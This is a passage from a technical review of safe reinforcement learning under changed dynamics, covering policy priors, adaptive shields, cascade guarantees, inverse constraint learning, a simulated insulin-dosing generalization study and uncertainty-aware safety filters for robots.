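This appears to contradict the theorem, even though the prediction in the example is exact. The theorem seems to need an extra condition, for example that no single step can unexpectedly use up a large part of the budget. If the unexpected cost of each step is small, the agent can exceed the budget only slightly before the prior policy takes over. The rule therefore suits costs that build up gradually, such as time spent in a hazardous area, better than sudden failures, such as the Minitaur's falls.

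### SOOPER with the wrong dynamics

The team trained prior policies under shifted dynamics in five simulated tasks and continued training under the true dynamics. The tasks came from a set of walking and balancing problems, Safety Gym and a race-car simulator. The team compared its method with SAILR, which also hands control to a backup policy, and with two standard algorithms for CMDPs. All of the methods started from the same prior policies, and the team repeated every experiment five times.

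The safety measure was the highest average cost that each method reached at any point in training. This is a stricter test than the cost of the finished policy, but it still averages over episodes and could miss a single bad one. SOOPER stayed within budget throughout training in all five tasks. Its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within budget.

In a sixth test, the agent had to swing up a pole using only camera images. The researchers trained an image-based policy under shifted dynamics, then had SOOPER learn its model from that policy's internal summary of the images. SOOPER met the constraint and achieved nearly the best possible reward. This suggests it can work without direct access to the physical state, at least if the pre-trained image network still captures the information needed for safety.

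The prior policy can also come from recorded data instead of a simulator. In another experiment, SOOPER started with a policy trained on two million recorded steps of a Safety Gym navigation task. It improved on that policy while staying within budget, and outperformed the comparison methods.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The control loop ran 60 times per second, with delays in the motors and the motion-capture system that measured the car's position. The prior policy came from a simulator based on physical equations, and all further training happened on the real car. In five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and satisfied the cost constraint throughout.

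The car stayed within budget while its policy was changing, which is stronger evidence than a successful zero-shot run. But the car could return to its starting position after each attempt. The open problems listed in the paper include learning without such resets and limiting the probability of entering particular states.

### Inferring the dynamics during an episode

SOOPER improves its model over many episodes in one target. If the load or the floor changes from one episode to the next, the agent needs to adapt much faster. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) studies robots whose mass, inertia, damping, friction and gravity change every episode. The agent can't observe these values, so it infers their effects from its recent movements.

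The tool for this is a function encoder, which describes all the possible dynamics as mixtures of the same building blocks:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t, a_t).$$

The functions $g_i$ are neural networks trained beforehand on varied dynamics and then left unchanged. During an episode, the agent only has to find the coefficients $b_i$ that best fit its recent transitions. This is a least-squares problem with $k$ unknowns, which is quick to solve. The policy receives the coefficients as extra inputs, so it can adapt without further training.

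A simplified version for the braking robot needs only one coefficient, friction. If full braking for a tenth of a second reduces the speed from 3 to 2.56 metres per second, the friction is about 0.45, and the robot can calculate that it needs roughly a metre to stop. But it learns this only by braking hard, because its motion while coasting is consistent with either a slippery or a dry floor.

The agent also needs to know how far to trust its predictions. Conformal prediction derives an error margin from past errors. Suppose the agent has recorded 99 prediction errors and accepts a 2 per cent chance that the next one will exceed the margin. It then uses the 98th smallest error as the margin. If the next error arises in the same way as the earlier ones, it will stay within the margin with a probability of at least 98 per cent, whatever the shape of the error distribution.

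A moving robot's errors change in kind, for instance when it speeds up or enters a new area, so Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version that adjusts the margin as new errors arrive. The shield applies no conformal margin during the first 100 steps of each episode, while the method gathers data, so the agent is least protected when it has the least information about the dynamics.

### How the adaptive shield chooses actions

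While the robot is far enough from any hazard, the policy acts freely. Closer in, the shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts the next state for each and computes a safety score:

$$\text{score}(a) = \hat{m}(a) - 2L\,\Gamma_t.$$

Here $\hat{m}(a)$ is the predicted safety margin after action $a$, such as the distance to the nearest hazard minus the permitted minimum. $\Gamma_t$ is the conformal error margin, and $L$ limits how much a prediction error can change the safety margin. The factor of 2 accounts for possible errors in the predicted positions of both the robot and the hazard. The shield picks at random among the highest-scoring actions with a positive score. If no score is positive, it takes the highest-scoring action.

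The shield typically predicts only one or two steps ahead because errors accumulate with each step, so a robot that needs ten steps to stop could get its warning too late. SQRL's critic estimates risk further ahead, but it can't infer a new friction value.

Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

$$\delta + \bar{\epsilon}\,(1-\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that a prediction error exceeds its margin, and $\bar{\epsilon}$ is the share of steps at which no action has a positive score. They set $\delta$ to 2 per cent. If a suitable action is always available, up to 20 steps in 1,000 may still be unsafe. If none is available 5 per cent of the time, the limit rises to about 69 steps. The theorem assumes that the error margins stay accurate and that the shield samples enough actions to find a safe one when it exists. Nobody knows $\bar{\epsilon}$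 in advance, so the bound explains where violations come from but can't certify a robot before it runs.

### Measured violation rates

The experiments used two simulated robots, Point and Car, with four tasks each. The researchers trained the function encoder on 1,000 episodes from an existing policy. Physical parameters ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 during training. The final tests added obstacles and used parameters outside that range, either from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5. Each result is based on three training runs.

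The complete method combines the shield with a training term that discourages actions with a high expected cost. Kwon and colleagues report that this combination consistently balanced reward and safety better than six earlier algorithms, even outside the training range. Those algorithms received the true physical parameters as inputs, while the new method had to infer them. Some of the earlier algorithms also had low violation rates but earned much less reward.

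The detailed figures are less clear-cut. The next table gives the percentage of unsafe steps in a separate experiment that varied how many actions the shield samples. RCPO is a standard constrained algorithm, and Kwon and colleagues added their method to it.

| Robot and task | RCPO alone | Full method, 5 samples | Full method, 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 2.50 | 2.27 | 2.29 |
| Point, button | 1.69 | 2.43 | 1.98 |
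| Point, push | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Point, circle | 2.47 | 1.38 | 2.16 |
| Car, goal | 2.23 | 2.12 | 1.84 |
| Car, button | 1.89 | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| Car, push | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Car, circle | 1.58 | 1.28 | 1.44 |

With five samples, the full method had fewer violations than RCPO in six of the eight tasks, but the average violation rate fell only from 1.70 to 1.58 per cent. With ten samples, the rate was lower than RCPO's in four tasks and averaged 1.64 per cent. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. For example, the result for Point's goal task with five samples was 2.27 ± 0.60. Even RCPO alone averaged less than the 2 per cent that the theorem permits in the best case.

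Kwon and colleagues found no consistent benefit from sampling more actions and attribute this mainly to prediction errors. Large errors widen the margin, and the safety scores may then rank actions wrongly. The shield activated in 7 to 29 per cent of steps, depending on the task, and lengthened an episode's running time by up to 45 per cent. All tests were in simulation.

### Training on a simplified machine

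Sometimes the unknown dynamics are confined to one part of the machine. A quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, moves sideways by tilting, but its position doesn't affect how it tilts. Engineers call this a cascade, in which an inner state (the tilt and its rate of change) influences an outer state (the position and velocity), but not the reverse.

Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, use this structure to avoid simulating the whole machine. They train a policy on a reduced model in which the aircraft immediately reaches the tilt the policy requests. On the full system, a conventional controller turns each request into motor commands, and the real tilt lags behind the request. The theory allows only this tracking error as a difference between the two systems.

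During training, the expected number of steps outside a safe region must stay below $\delta$. Leaving the region even once adds at least one step outside it, so the probability of ever leaving is at most $\delta$.

To transfer the guarantee, Rabiei and colleagues assume that the average tracking error $e_t$ satisfies

$$e_t \le \alpha\, e_{t-1} + \beta\, d_t,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the old error that remains after one step, $d_t$ limits the expected change in the request, and $\beta$ sets how much error that change adds. If the initial error is $e_0$ and the limits $d_t$ add up to at most $D$, summing the resulting geometric series gives a total error of at most $(e_0 + \beta D)/(1-\alpha)$. They also assume that each unit of tracking error changes the probabilities of the next outer state by at most $L$. The probability of staying safe for the whole flight is then at least

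$$1 - \delta - \frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0 + \beta D).$$

Suppose $\delta = 0.05$, $L = 0.02$, $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.5$, and there is no initial error. If the requests change by a total of 1 unit, the guaranteed probability is 0.90. If they change by 10 units, it falls to 0.45. A better inner controller, with $\alpha = 0.5$, raises it to 0.75. An engineer can therefore improve the guarantee by tuning a conventional controller or by training the policy to make smoother requests, without collecting failures in the target.

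The bound weakens on long flights because every change in the request adds to $D$. It also weakens for more precise machines because it measures differences between transitions by total variation. If the motion noise is Gaussian, halving its standard deviation roughly doubles $L$. A nearly noiseless quadrotor may therefore have no useful guarantee, even if its tilt follows the requests closely.

Rabiei and colleagues illustrate the theory with a quadrotor navigation task, where preserving safety depended on how quickly and accurately the inner controller tracked the requests. The result assumes that the reduced model predicts the outer motion exactly whenever the tilt is correct, so it doesn't cover every change in dynamics. An unexpected load violates this assumption because a heavier aircraft accelerates less at the same tilt and thrust. Wind that the reduced model leaves out also violates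 it.

### What each method needs

| Method | Data from the target | Knowledge of possible dynamics | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPiDR, As and colleagues | None for the first run, some to tune the penalty | Range of simulator parameters | Simulations, race car, Unitree Go1 |
| SOOPER, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* | Throughout training | Enough to obtain a safe prior policy, or recorded data | Simulations, race car |
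| Adaptive shielding, Kwon and colleagues | Recent steps of each episode | Varied training data | Simulations |
| Cascade method, Rabiei and colleagues | None to train the policy | Exact outer dynamics and limits on the tracking error | Quadrotor navigation task |

SPiDR is the natural choice for a first run on a new robot if an engineer can name a plausible range for each parameter. SOOPER can then recover some of the reward lost to SPiDR's caution, if the robot can return to a starting position after each attempt. The adaptive shield is the only one of the three designed for dynamics that change with every episode, but its measured benefit is small.

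The hardware evidence comes from two overlapping teams at ETH Zurich, both using a small remote-controlled race car. Their experiments show that a robot can meet an average cost budget despite an inaccurate simulator, but five or ten trials per policy are too few to establish how often a rare, serious accident would occur.

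## Do constraints inferred from demonstrations carry over better?

An engineer can define a fall in one line of code, but listing everything a careful driver avoids is much harder. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers such constraints from demonstrations by experts who already respect them. Most versions assume that the expert's reward function is known, so they can treat any reward the expert passed up as evidence of a constraint.

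*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but a lion occupies it, so the expert takes the upper one. The simulator contains no lion, so an agent trained there for reward alone would choose the lower bridge and be eaten in the real world. An agent that also learns from the expert's detour can infer that it should avoid the lower bridge without encountering the lion.

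Constraints inferred from demonstrations take the form of a cost function, so the new agent can plan its own way to avoid whatever is forbidden. But the inferred function is a guess, because many different cost functions can explain the same demonstrations.

### From demonstrations to a constraint

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) selects the constraints that make the demonstrations most likely. It assumes that an expert prefers trajectories with more reward but never enters the forbidden set $C$. If the environment has no randomness, the probability of the demonstrations $\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_N$ is

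$$p(\mathcal{D} \mid C) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\tau_i))\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau_i)}{Z_C}.$$

Here $\mathbb{1}_C$ is 1 for a trajectory that avoids the forbidden set and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ measures how consistently the expert seeks reward. $Z_C$ is the sum of $\exp(\beta\, r(\tau))$ over all allowed trajectories.

Suppose three routes earn rewards of 3, 2 and 1, $\beta$ is 1, and the expert always takes the route worth 2. Without any constraint, the formula gives that choice a probability of 24 per cent. Forbidding only the route worth 3 raises the probability to 73 per cent, while forbidding only the route worth 1 raises it to 27 per cent. The demonstrations are therefore strong evidence that the route worth 3 is forbidden, but almost no evidence about whether the route worth 1 is.

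Forbidding both routes raises the probability to 100 per cent. Maximising likelihood alone would therefore forbid everything the expert didn't do. The 2019 method counters this by starting with no constraints and adding the most useful one at each step, but it requires a finite number of states and known dynamics. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of forbidden items with a neural network, $\zeta(s,a)$, whose output is close to 1 for allowed actions and close to 0 for forbidden ones. They also penalise the network for forbidding too much.

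Their algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while avoiding what the network currently forbids.
2. Compare the policy's trajectories with the expert's, and adjust the network to allow more of what the expert did and less of what only the policy did.

The second step follows the gradient

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla \log \zeta(\tau_i) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \nabla \log \zeta(\hat{\tau}_j),$$

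where $\hat{\tau}_1, \ldots, \hat{\tau}_M$ are the policy's trajectories and $\zeta(\tau)$ is the product of the network's outputs along a trajectory. Once the policy behaves like the expert, the two averages cancel out. Until then, the policy keeps trying forbidden routes, so this training belongs in a simulator. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same alternation as the core of the whole approach.

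### From a healthy robot to a damaged one

Anwar and colleagues tested transfer with the Ant, a simulated legged robot with 113 state variables and eight motor commands. It earned reward for moving away from its starting point in any direction. Moving backwards was easier than moving forwards, so the researchers forbade all positions more than 3 units behind the start. The network learned this constraint from 45 expert trajectories.

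They then gave the constraint to two other robots. One was an Ant with two legs disabled, which changes the dynamics. The other was a Point robot, which has a different body and received a new reward for moving around a circle of radius 10 units. If the circle is centred on the start, the constraint rules out about 40 per cent of it. Because position is the only state information the two robots share, the researchers retrained the network on the Ant's position alone before transferring it to Point.

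In five runs per robot, only the agents with the ICRL constraint matched the expert's performance. A variant of GAIL, an imitation method, had done equally well on the original Ant task, but its constraint failed in the transfer tests. Agents trained with that constraint never violated the true one, but they earned less than an agent trained without any constraint, even though that agent's test episodes ended as soon as it violated the true constraint. Anwar and colleagues infer that the GAIL variant's constraint forbade too much. This couldn't show up on the original task, because an agent that copies the expert doesn't need to enter the states that the constraint wrongly forbids.

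Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, repeated both tests with ten runs each. Their causal method considers only how the expert chose each action given the state at that moment, whereas the likelihood formula treats the whole trajectory as the expert's choice, even though part of it is luck in a random environment. The causal method performed slightly better than the method of Anwar and colleagues on both robots and much better than the GAIL variant, which also had far more violations. The imitation-based constraint transferred badly in both studies, but it was too strict in the earlier one and didn't prevent violations in this one.

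These tests are favourable to a transferred constraint. A line across the floor stays in the same place for every robot, and the original reward encouraged the Ant to cross it, so the expert's restraint was evidence of a constraint. Baert and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks use relatively simple constraints, often on location.

Inferred constraints can also fail before they are transferred to a new task. In their pendulum task, which also has a forbidden side, the learned policy violated the constraint in an average of 11 per cent of steps. Each test ended at its first violation, so at least 11 per cent of the tests included one.

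### Why a constraint transfers better than a penalty

Another approach includes the constraint in the reward instead of learning it separately. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this inverse reward correction. It looks for a correction $\Delta r$ that makes the expert's behaviour optimal for the reward $r + \Delta r$. By the paper's upper bounds, this is easier to learn, because ICRL needs $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times as many samples, which is 100 times as many at a discount of 0.9.

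The disadvantage appears when the reward changes. Suppose an unsafe path earns 2 and a safe path earns 1. A correction of −1.5 on the unsafe path is enough to explain why the expert avoids it, since the correction lowers its value to 0.5. In a new task, the unsafe path earns 2.5 and the safe one 0.5. With the same correction, the unsafe path is worth 1, so the agent takes it. A hard constraint rules out the unsafe path regardless of its reward.

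Yue and colleagues compared the two approaches in four small gridworlds. The target versions raised the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to 2, 7, 7 or 15, and the chance of a random move from 5 to 10 per cent. The corrected rewards led to unsafe policies in these targets. With the inferred constraints, the agents' costs fell to zero and their rewards approached the expert's.

These experiments raised the reward for a violation that already tempted the expert, but a new task may also reward violations that never did. Yue and colleagues prove that an inferred hard constraint keeps the agent out of a dangerous state-action pair only if that pair would have earned more than the expert's behaviour in both tasks. The route worth 1 in the earlier example doesn't meet this condition. Their definition of a valid cost function even requires that an action with so little reward have an expected cost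 no higher than the expert's own. If a new reward makes that route worth 5, the agent will take it even if there is a lion on it.

Their proof also requires a hard constraint, which allows no cost. If the cost budget is above zero, the inferred costs no longer guarantee safety even for those pairs. But Yue and colleagues argue that the inferred costs still hold up better than a correction does when the reward changes.

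A budget also makes it harder to learn a penalty that suits several tasks. Suppose an agent may use a shortcut at most half the time, and the alternative earns nothing. If the shortcut earns 2, only a penalty of exactly 2 makes the agent willing to mix the two options. With a smaller penalty it always takes the shortcut, and with a larger one it never does. If the shortcut earns 3 in another task, the penalty has to be 3, so no single penalty explains an expert who mixes the options in both tasks. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a shared penalty may not exist, even when both rewards are known.

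### Allowing only mixtures of safe behaviour

ICRL normally starts with everything allowed and adds prohibitions, whereas CoCoRL, a method from Lindner and colleagues, allows only what the demonstrations show to be safe. CoCoRL doesn't require knowledge of the demonstrators' rewards, and the demonstrators may be poor at their tasks as long as they are safe.

CoCoRL summarises each demonstrator's policy $\pi_i$ by its expected discounted feature totals, $\mathbf{f}(\pi_i)$, which are the successor features of the old policies described earlier. The true costs are unknown, but the method assumes that they are weighted sums of these features. If two policies both satisfy a limit on such a sum, any mixture of their totals satisfies it too. The safe set therefore contains every policy $\pi$ for which

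$$\mathbf{f}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i\, \mathbf{f}(\pi_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i = 1.$$

For example, one driver speeds for 4 seconds and never tailgates, while another tailgates for 6 seconds and never speeds. If both are safe, so is a driver who speeds for 2 seconds and tailgates for 3. A driver who speeds for 4 seconds and tailgates for 6 is outside the set and might break a limit, such as 6 seconds for the two combined. The set also excludes a driver who does neither, even though that driver is presumably the safest. More demonstrations would enlarge the set.

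In practice, the feature totals are estimated from recorded trajectories, and Lindner and colleagues bound how many each demonstrator must supply. With ten features, three true constraints, 200 demonstrators and a discount factor of 0.9, about 470 trajectories each are enough to keep any excess cost below a tenth of the maximum, with 95 per cent confidence.

A new reward doesn't affect the safe set. Lindner and colleagues state their theorem for unchanged dynamics, but its central argument also holds under new dynamics if the features, costs and limits stay the same. A policy is then safe if the totals it produces in the target lie in the set, though new dynamics may leave no policy that can achieve such totals.

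They compared CoCoRL with an idealised form of imitation, which keeps the demonstrators' own policies and picks the best one for each new reward. The first tests used 100 random gridworlds, each with 20 goals and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times.

| Test in the gridworlds | CoCoRL | Idealised imitation | Inferred reward penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of task | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
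| New goals | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Random moves fall from 20 per cent to none | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

With new goals, the old policies remain safe because they visit the same cells as before, but when the dynamics change, they visit different cells. CoCoRL then finds a new policy and keeps its cell visits within the levels that the demonstrations showed to be safe.

The second set of tests used a simulated road junction. In one test, CoCoRL learned from cars turning left and right, then had to drive straight on. In another, it learned among very defensive drivers, then had to drive among very aggressive ones. Every policy it found within its safe set was truly safe, and with about 200 demonstrations the policies also earned high rewards. With fewer demonstrations, the search sometimes found no acceptable policy, so the car fell back on a default controller that stands still before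 the junction and earns no reward.

The inferred penalties did worse. With them, the cars usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward, and violations became much more frequent when the reward changed. Imitation performed poorly when the car had to go straight, because no demonstrator had done so. Imitation also became unsafe among the aggressive drivers.

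These results are for finished policies. In the gridworlds, the researchers calculated the best policy directly from known dynamics, and at the junction the search relied on random exploration in a simulator. An agent learning by trial and error in the target could still fail during training, as it could with a hand-written cost function.

### Demonstrations from several tasks

Demonstrations from several tasks can reveal more of the constraint, because a single reward gives the expert a reason to violate it in only a few ways. In the three-route example, suppose a second task reverses the rewards, so the route that was worth 1 is now worth 3. If the expert takes that route, the constraint must allow it. If the expert takes the middle route again, that is strong evidence that the constraint forbids the route now worth 3, which the first task revealed almost nothing about.

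Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, describe a method for this by Kim and colleagues (2023). It is a game between a constraint and one learning policy for each of $K$ tasks. Each policy maximises its own reward within the current constraint. The algorithm then chooses a new cost function that separates these policies from the experts as clearly as possible:

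$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c}\; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[J(\pi_k, c) - J(\pi_k^E, c)\big],$$

where $J(\pi, c)$ is the expected total cost of a policy and $\pi_k^E$ is the expert's policy for task $k$. In each round, the full method averages over the policies from all rounds so far. A cost on something that the experts also do lowers the score, so every additional expert can remove a needless prohibition.

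Lindner and colleagues show that CoCoRL's average loss of reward shrinks to zero as demonstrations accumulate, provided that the rewards are weighted sums of the features, the demonstrators are optimal, and the new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones. The result does not cover kinds of tasks that the demonstrators never faced.

Adding more safe demonstrations does not provide examples of failure. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) also tries to infer constraints without such examples, using the demonstrators' optimality as evidence.

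### New dynamics

Qadri and colleagues show that an inferred constraint usually marks every state from which failure is inevitable under the expert's dynamics. This set, called the backward reachable tube, is larger than the danger itself, such as a tree or a wall.

A safe expert never enters a state from which hitting the tree is inevitable. An expert who avoids only the tree therefore behaves exactly like one who avoids all such states, and safe demonstrations can't distinguish between the two constraints. Qadri and colleagues prove that an exact version of ICRL recovers the larger set of forbidden states if the expert spreads its behaviour over all safe options. A real expert probably also leaves some safe states unvisited, which makes the inferred set even larger.

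A constraint inferred from an expert's demonstrations on a floor with good grip would therefore be too lenient for the braking robot on a slippery floor, as its old critic was. Qadri and colleagues warn against transferring such a constraint unchanged to a system with different dynamics.

Marking states from which failure is inevitable also has an advantage when the dynamics stay the same, because the constraint then includes some of what a safety critic would predict. The Ant experiments tested little of this because their constraint concerned only position, and a robot that can stop almost immediately has nearly the same forbidden region however its legs work.

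Sometimes the rule depends on conditions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives the example that cars merging on a highway must keep a greater distance in bad weather. A distance inferred from demonstrations on dry days would be too short in a storm, even if the inference were perfect.

A more general ambiguity affects cost functions that take graded values. For any function $h$ of the state, the two costs $c$ and

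$$c'(s,a) = c(s,a) + h(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[h(s')\big]$$

lead to the same preferences between policies under the dynamics $P$. The added terms cancel out along each path on average, except for a constant that depends on the starting state. This is known as potential shaping. No demonstration under $P$ can reveal which of the two costs is the true one.

Under different dynamics, the terms no longer cancel out. Suppose $h$ is 1 near an edge and 0 everywhere else, and an action always takes the robot from safe ground to the edge, after which the robot moves away. With a discount of 0.9, $c'$ subtracts 0.9 when the robot takes the action and adds 1 at the next step, which is worth 0.9 after discounting. If the action reaches the edge only half the time in the target, $c'$ still subtracts 0.9, but the addition is worth 0.45 on average, so the discounted total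 is 0.45 too low.

Yue and colleagues use this ambiguity to bound how much performance a transferred cost function can lose. They measure the angle $\theta_{\max}$ between the shaping terms that are possible under the old dynamics and those that are possible under the new ones. Their bound on the loss is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{2}{\eta}\,\max\left\{\frac{d_1^2 \sin^2\theta_{\max}}{2},\; \frac{2\varepsilon_1}{\sigma_R}\right\},$$

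where $d_1$ measures the error in the inferred cost function, $\varepsilon_1$ is the loss with the new reward under the old dynamics, and $\eta$ and $\sigma_R$ are constants. If the dynamics don't change, the angle is zero and only the second term remains. Increasing the angle from 10 to 30 degrees makes the first term about eight times larger. The bound assumes that the true constraint is the same in both environments and that every policy visits every allowed state with at least some minimum probability. It limits the loss in a combined score of reward and cost, so it doesn't guarantee safety on its own.

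Yue and colleagues summarize earlier work on inferring rewards, which found that a learned reward transfers to arbitrary dynamics only if the demonstrations determine it up to a constant. Demonstrations from several experts can do this if the experts share the same reward but act under sufficiently different dynamics. These results concern ordinary rewards rather than constraints, but potential shaping creates the same ambiguity in both.

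For the braking robot, this would mean collecting demonstrations on floors with different grip. An expert on the dry floor safely enters some states that an expert on the slippery floor has to avoid, so the two sets of demonstrations together show that the danger is closer to the wall than the slippery-floor demonstrations alone suggest. An agent with this more accurate constraint would still have to work out its own stopping distance. More demonstrations on the same floor couldn't resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping, no matter how many tasks they covered.

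## Where does learned safety fail outside its training conditions?

An insulin dose that suits one person can be dangerous for another, because bodies differ in how quickly and how strongly insulin lowers blood glucose. This makes advising people with diabetes a hard test of transferred safety, since the agent can't observe how the dynamics change from one patient to the next. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained eight algorithms for CMDPs on one simulated patient at a time and tested the finished policies on new patients.

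### Unfamiliar patients

The simulator covers type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump and type 2 diabetes with and without one. Each policy recommends insulin doses and meals, and a behaviour model determines whether the patient follows the advice. The team trained separate policies for children, adolescents and adults, each on one patient in one-day episodes. It then tested the policies for seven days on nine new patients, without further training.

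The main measure is time in range, the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. A second measure, the risk index, penalises low values more than high ones. By its formula, a reading 20 below the range scores about 22, while one 20 above it scores about 12. The safety requirements included a time in range above 80 per cent and an average risk below 5.

Seven of the eight algorithms met both requirements on the training patients, but none of the eight met either on the new patients. The seven lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in range, with an average loss of 10.4 points, or about two and a half hours a day. The eighth, PCPO, had kept even its training patients in range only 37 per cent of the time.

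The table shows time in range on both groups, followed by the percentage points that a run-time shield added for each type of diabetes.

| Algorithm | Training patients (%) | New patients (%) | Shield, type 1 | Shield, type 2 with pump | Shield, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3 | 75.2 | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
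| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8 | 74.4 | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

The shield resembles the adaptive shield for robots with hidden parameters. It predicts glucose over the next two hours as a weighted mixture of learned trajectories and fits the weights to the patient's history. If an action would take the predicted glucose below 80 or too close to the upper limit, the shield makes that action less likely.

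The gap between 80 and the clinical limit of 70 allows for prediction errors. If the predictor overestimates glucose by more than 10 at most 5 per cent of the time, an action that passes the check has at least a 95 per cent chance of keeping glucose at 70 or above for the whole two hours.

When glucose is below 60, the shield prescribes carbohydrates and blocks insulin. Between 60 and 80, it turns off its predictive check because small errors in that range can trigger repeated, unnecessary corrections. The policy therefore acts without protection there, even when readings are already below the clinical limit.

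The gains of 13 to 14 points that Kwon and colleagues highlight for CPO and PPO-Lagrangian apply only to type 2 diabetes with a pump. Averaged over the three types, the two algorithms gained 7.8 and 8.9 points. With the shield, both kept patients in range about 87 per cent of the time, close to their unshielded results on the training patients. The comparison is rough, because the unshielded policies scored two to three points higher in these tests than in those reported in the table's second column of figures.

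Like SQRL's mask, the shield can only choose among actions that the policy already considers, so it helped PCPO only a little. Without a pump, it made glucose fluctuate more under three of the algorithms, though time in range improved. A simpler shield with fixed rules often did worse than no shield. It gave large doses when glucose was high, glucose then fell too far and triggered a meal, and the cycle repeated.

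All of this happened in simulation. An unannounced meal or acute stress could make the forecasts wrong, because neither would show up in the patient's recent history.

### A stiffer bag of sweets

The diabetes shield adjusts its predictions to each patient, but after training, the camera-based filter of Nakamura and colleagues does not update its model of how an open bag of sweets moves. The team trained the model on a red bag of Skittles on a wooden table, using 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of spills.

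They then replayed a recorded lift known to cause a spill and let the filter intervene. The filter prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags, and with the red bag on a black cloth. It failed with classic and peanut M&Ms, which have stiffer, more papery bags and contents of a different weight. With the classic M&Ms, the filter began to intervene before the spill but couldn't stop it.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest that their image encoder, which had been trained on a much larger set of pictures, recognised the different bags as similar objects. The part of the model that predicts movement had been trained on only one kind of bag. A new colour changes what the camera records but not how the sweets move, so the predictions still held.

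A few replays aren't enough to establish how often the filter fails on each kind of bag. Even with the familiar red bag and the filter on, a poorly trained policy spilled sweets in 4 of 15 lifts, although three of those spills lost only one sweet.

Gaps in the training data can also make a filter too cautious. In a driving simulation, Nakamura and colleagues trained the model on a car that only went straight or turned left. The resulting filter classified a position as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right.

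Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show the opposite error. Their simulated car had to avoid two regions, but the data contained no examples of it entering one of them. When the car was about to enter that region, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe position elsewhere. A filter that relies on this prediction would let the car drive in.

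### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

As a remedy, Seo and colleagues propose counting an unreliable prediction as a failure. They train several networks on the same data to predict the next state. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are missing. The measure of disagreement, $u$, excludes the randomness that each network predicts, whereas SPiDR's variance penalty includes it.

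They measure disagreement about the step from one state to the next instead of checking whether the predicted state looks familiar. A familiarity check would have missed the car's jump, because the predicted position was ordinary and safe and only the step to it was impossible.

The filter then uses the reachability formula with a new safety margin,

$$\tilde{\ell} = \min\big\{\ell,\; \kappa\,(\epsilon - u)\big\},$$

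where $\ell$ is the old margin, $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable disagreement and $\kappa$ is a scaling factor. Suppose a predicted state has a comfortable margin of 0.6, but the disagreement is 0.8 and the limit is 0.5. With $\kappa = 1$, the new margin is −0.3, so the state counts as a failure. The reachability calculation also marks every earlier state from which the robot can't avoid such a step. The robot can therefore turn back while its model is still reliable.

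The filter prevented failures in simulation and on a robot arm, even though the training data had limited coverage. In one test, a person steered the arm in a game of Jenga, and the data included few of the ways the tower can fall.

The filter also blocks harmless unfamiliar actions. Seo and colleagues use conformal prediction on recordings held back from training to set the limit so that at least a chosen share of familiar steps passes. If 1 per cent of familiar steps exceed the limit, a robot that makes 15 decisions per second gets a false alarm about every seven seconds. A looser limit reduces these alarms but lets more unfamiliar steps through. The guarantee covers only familiar steps, because nobody has a representative sample of situations the robot has never met.

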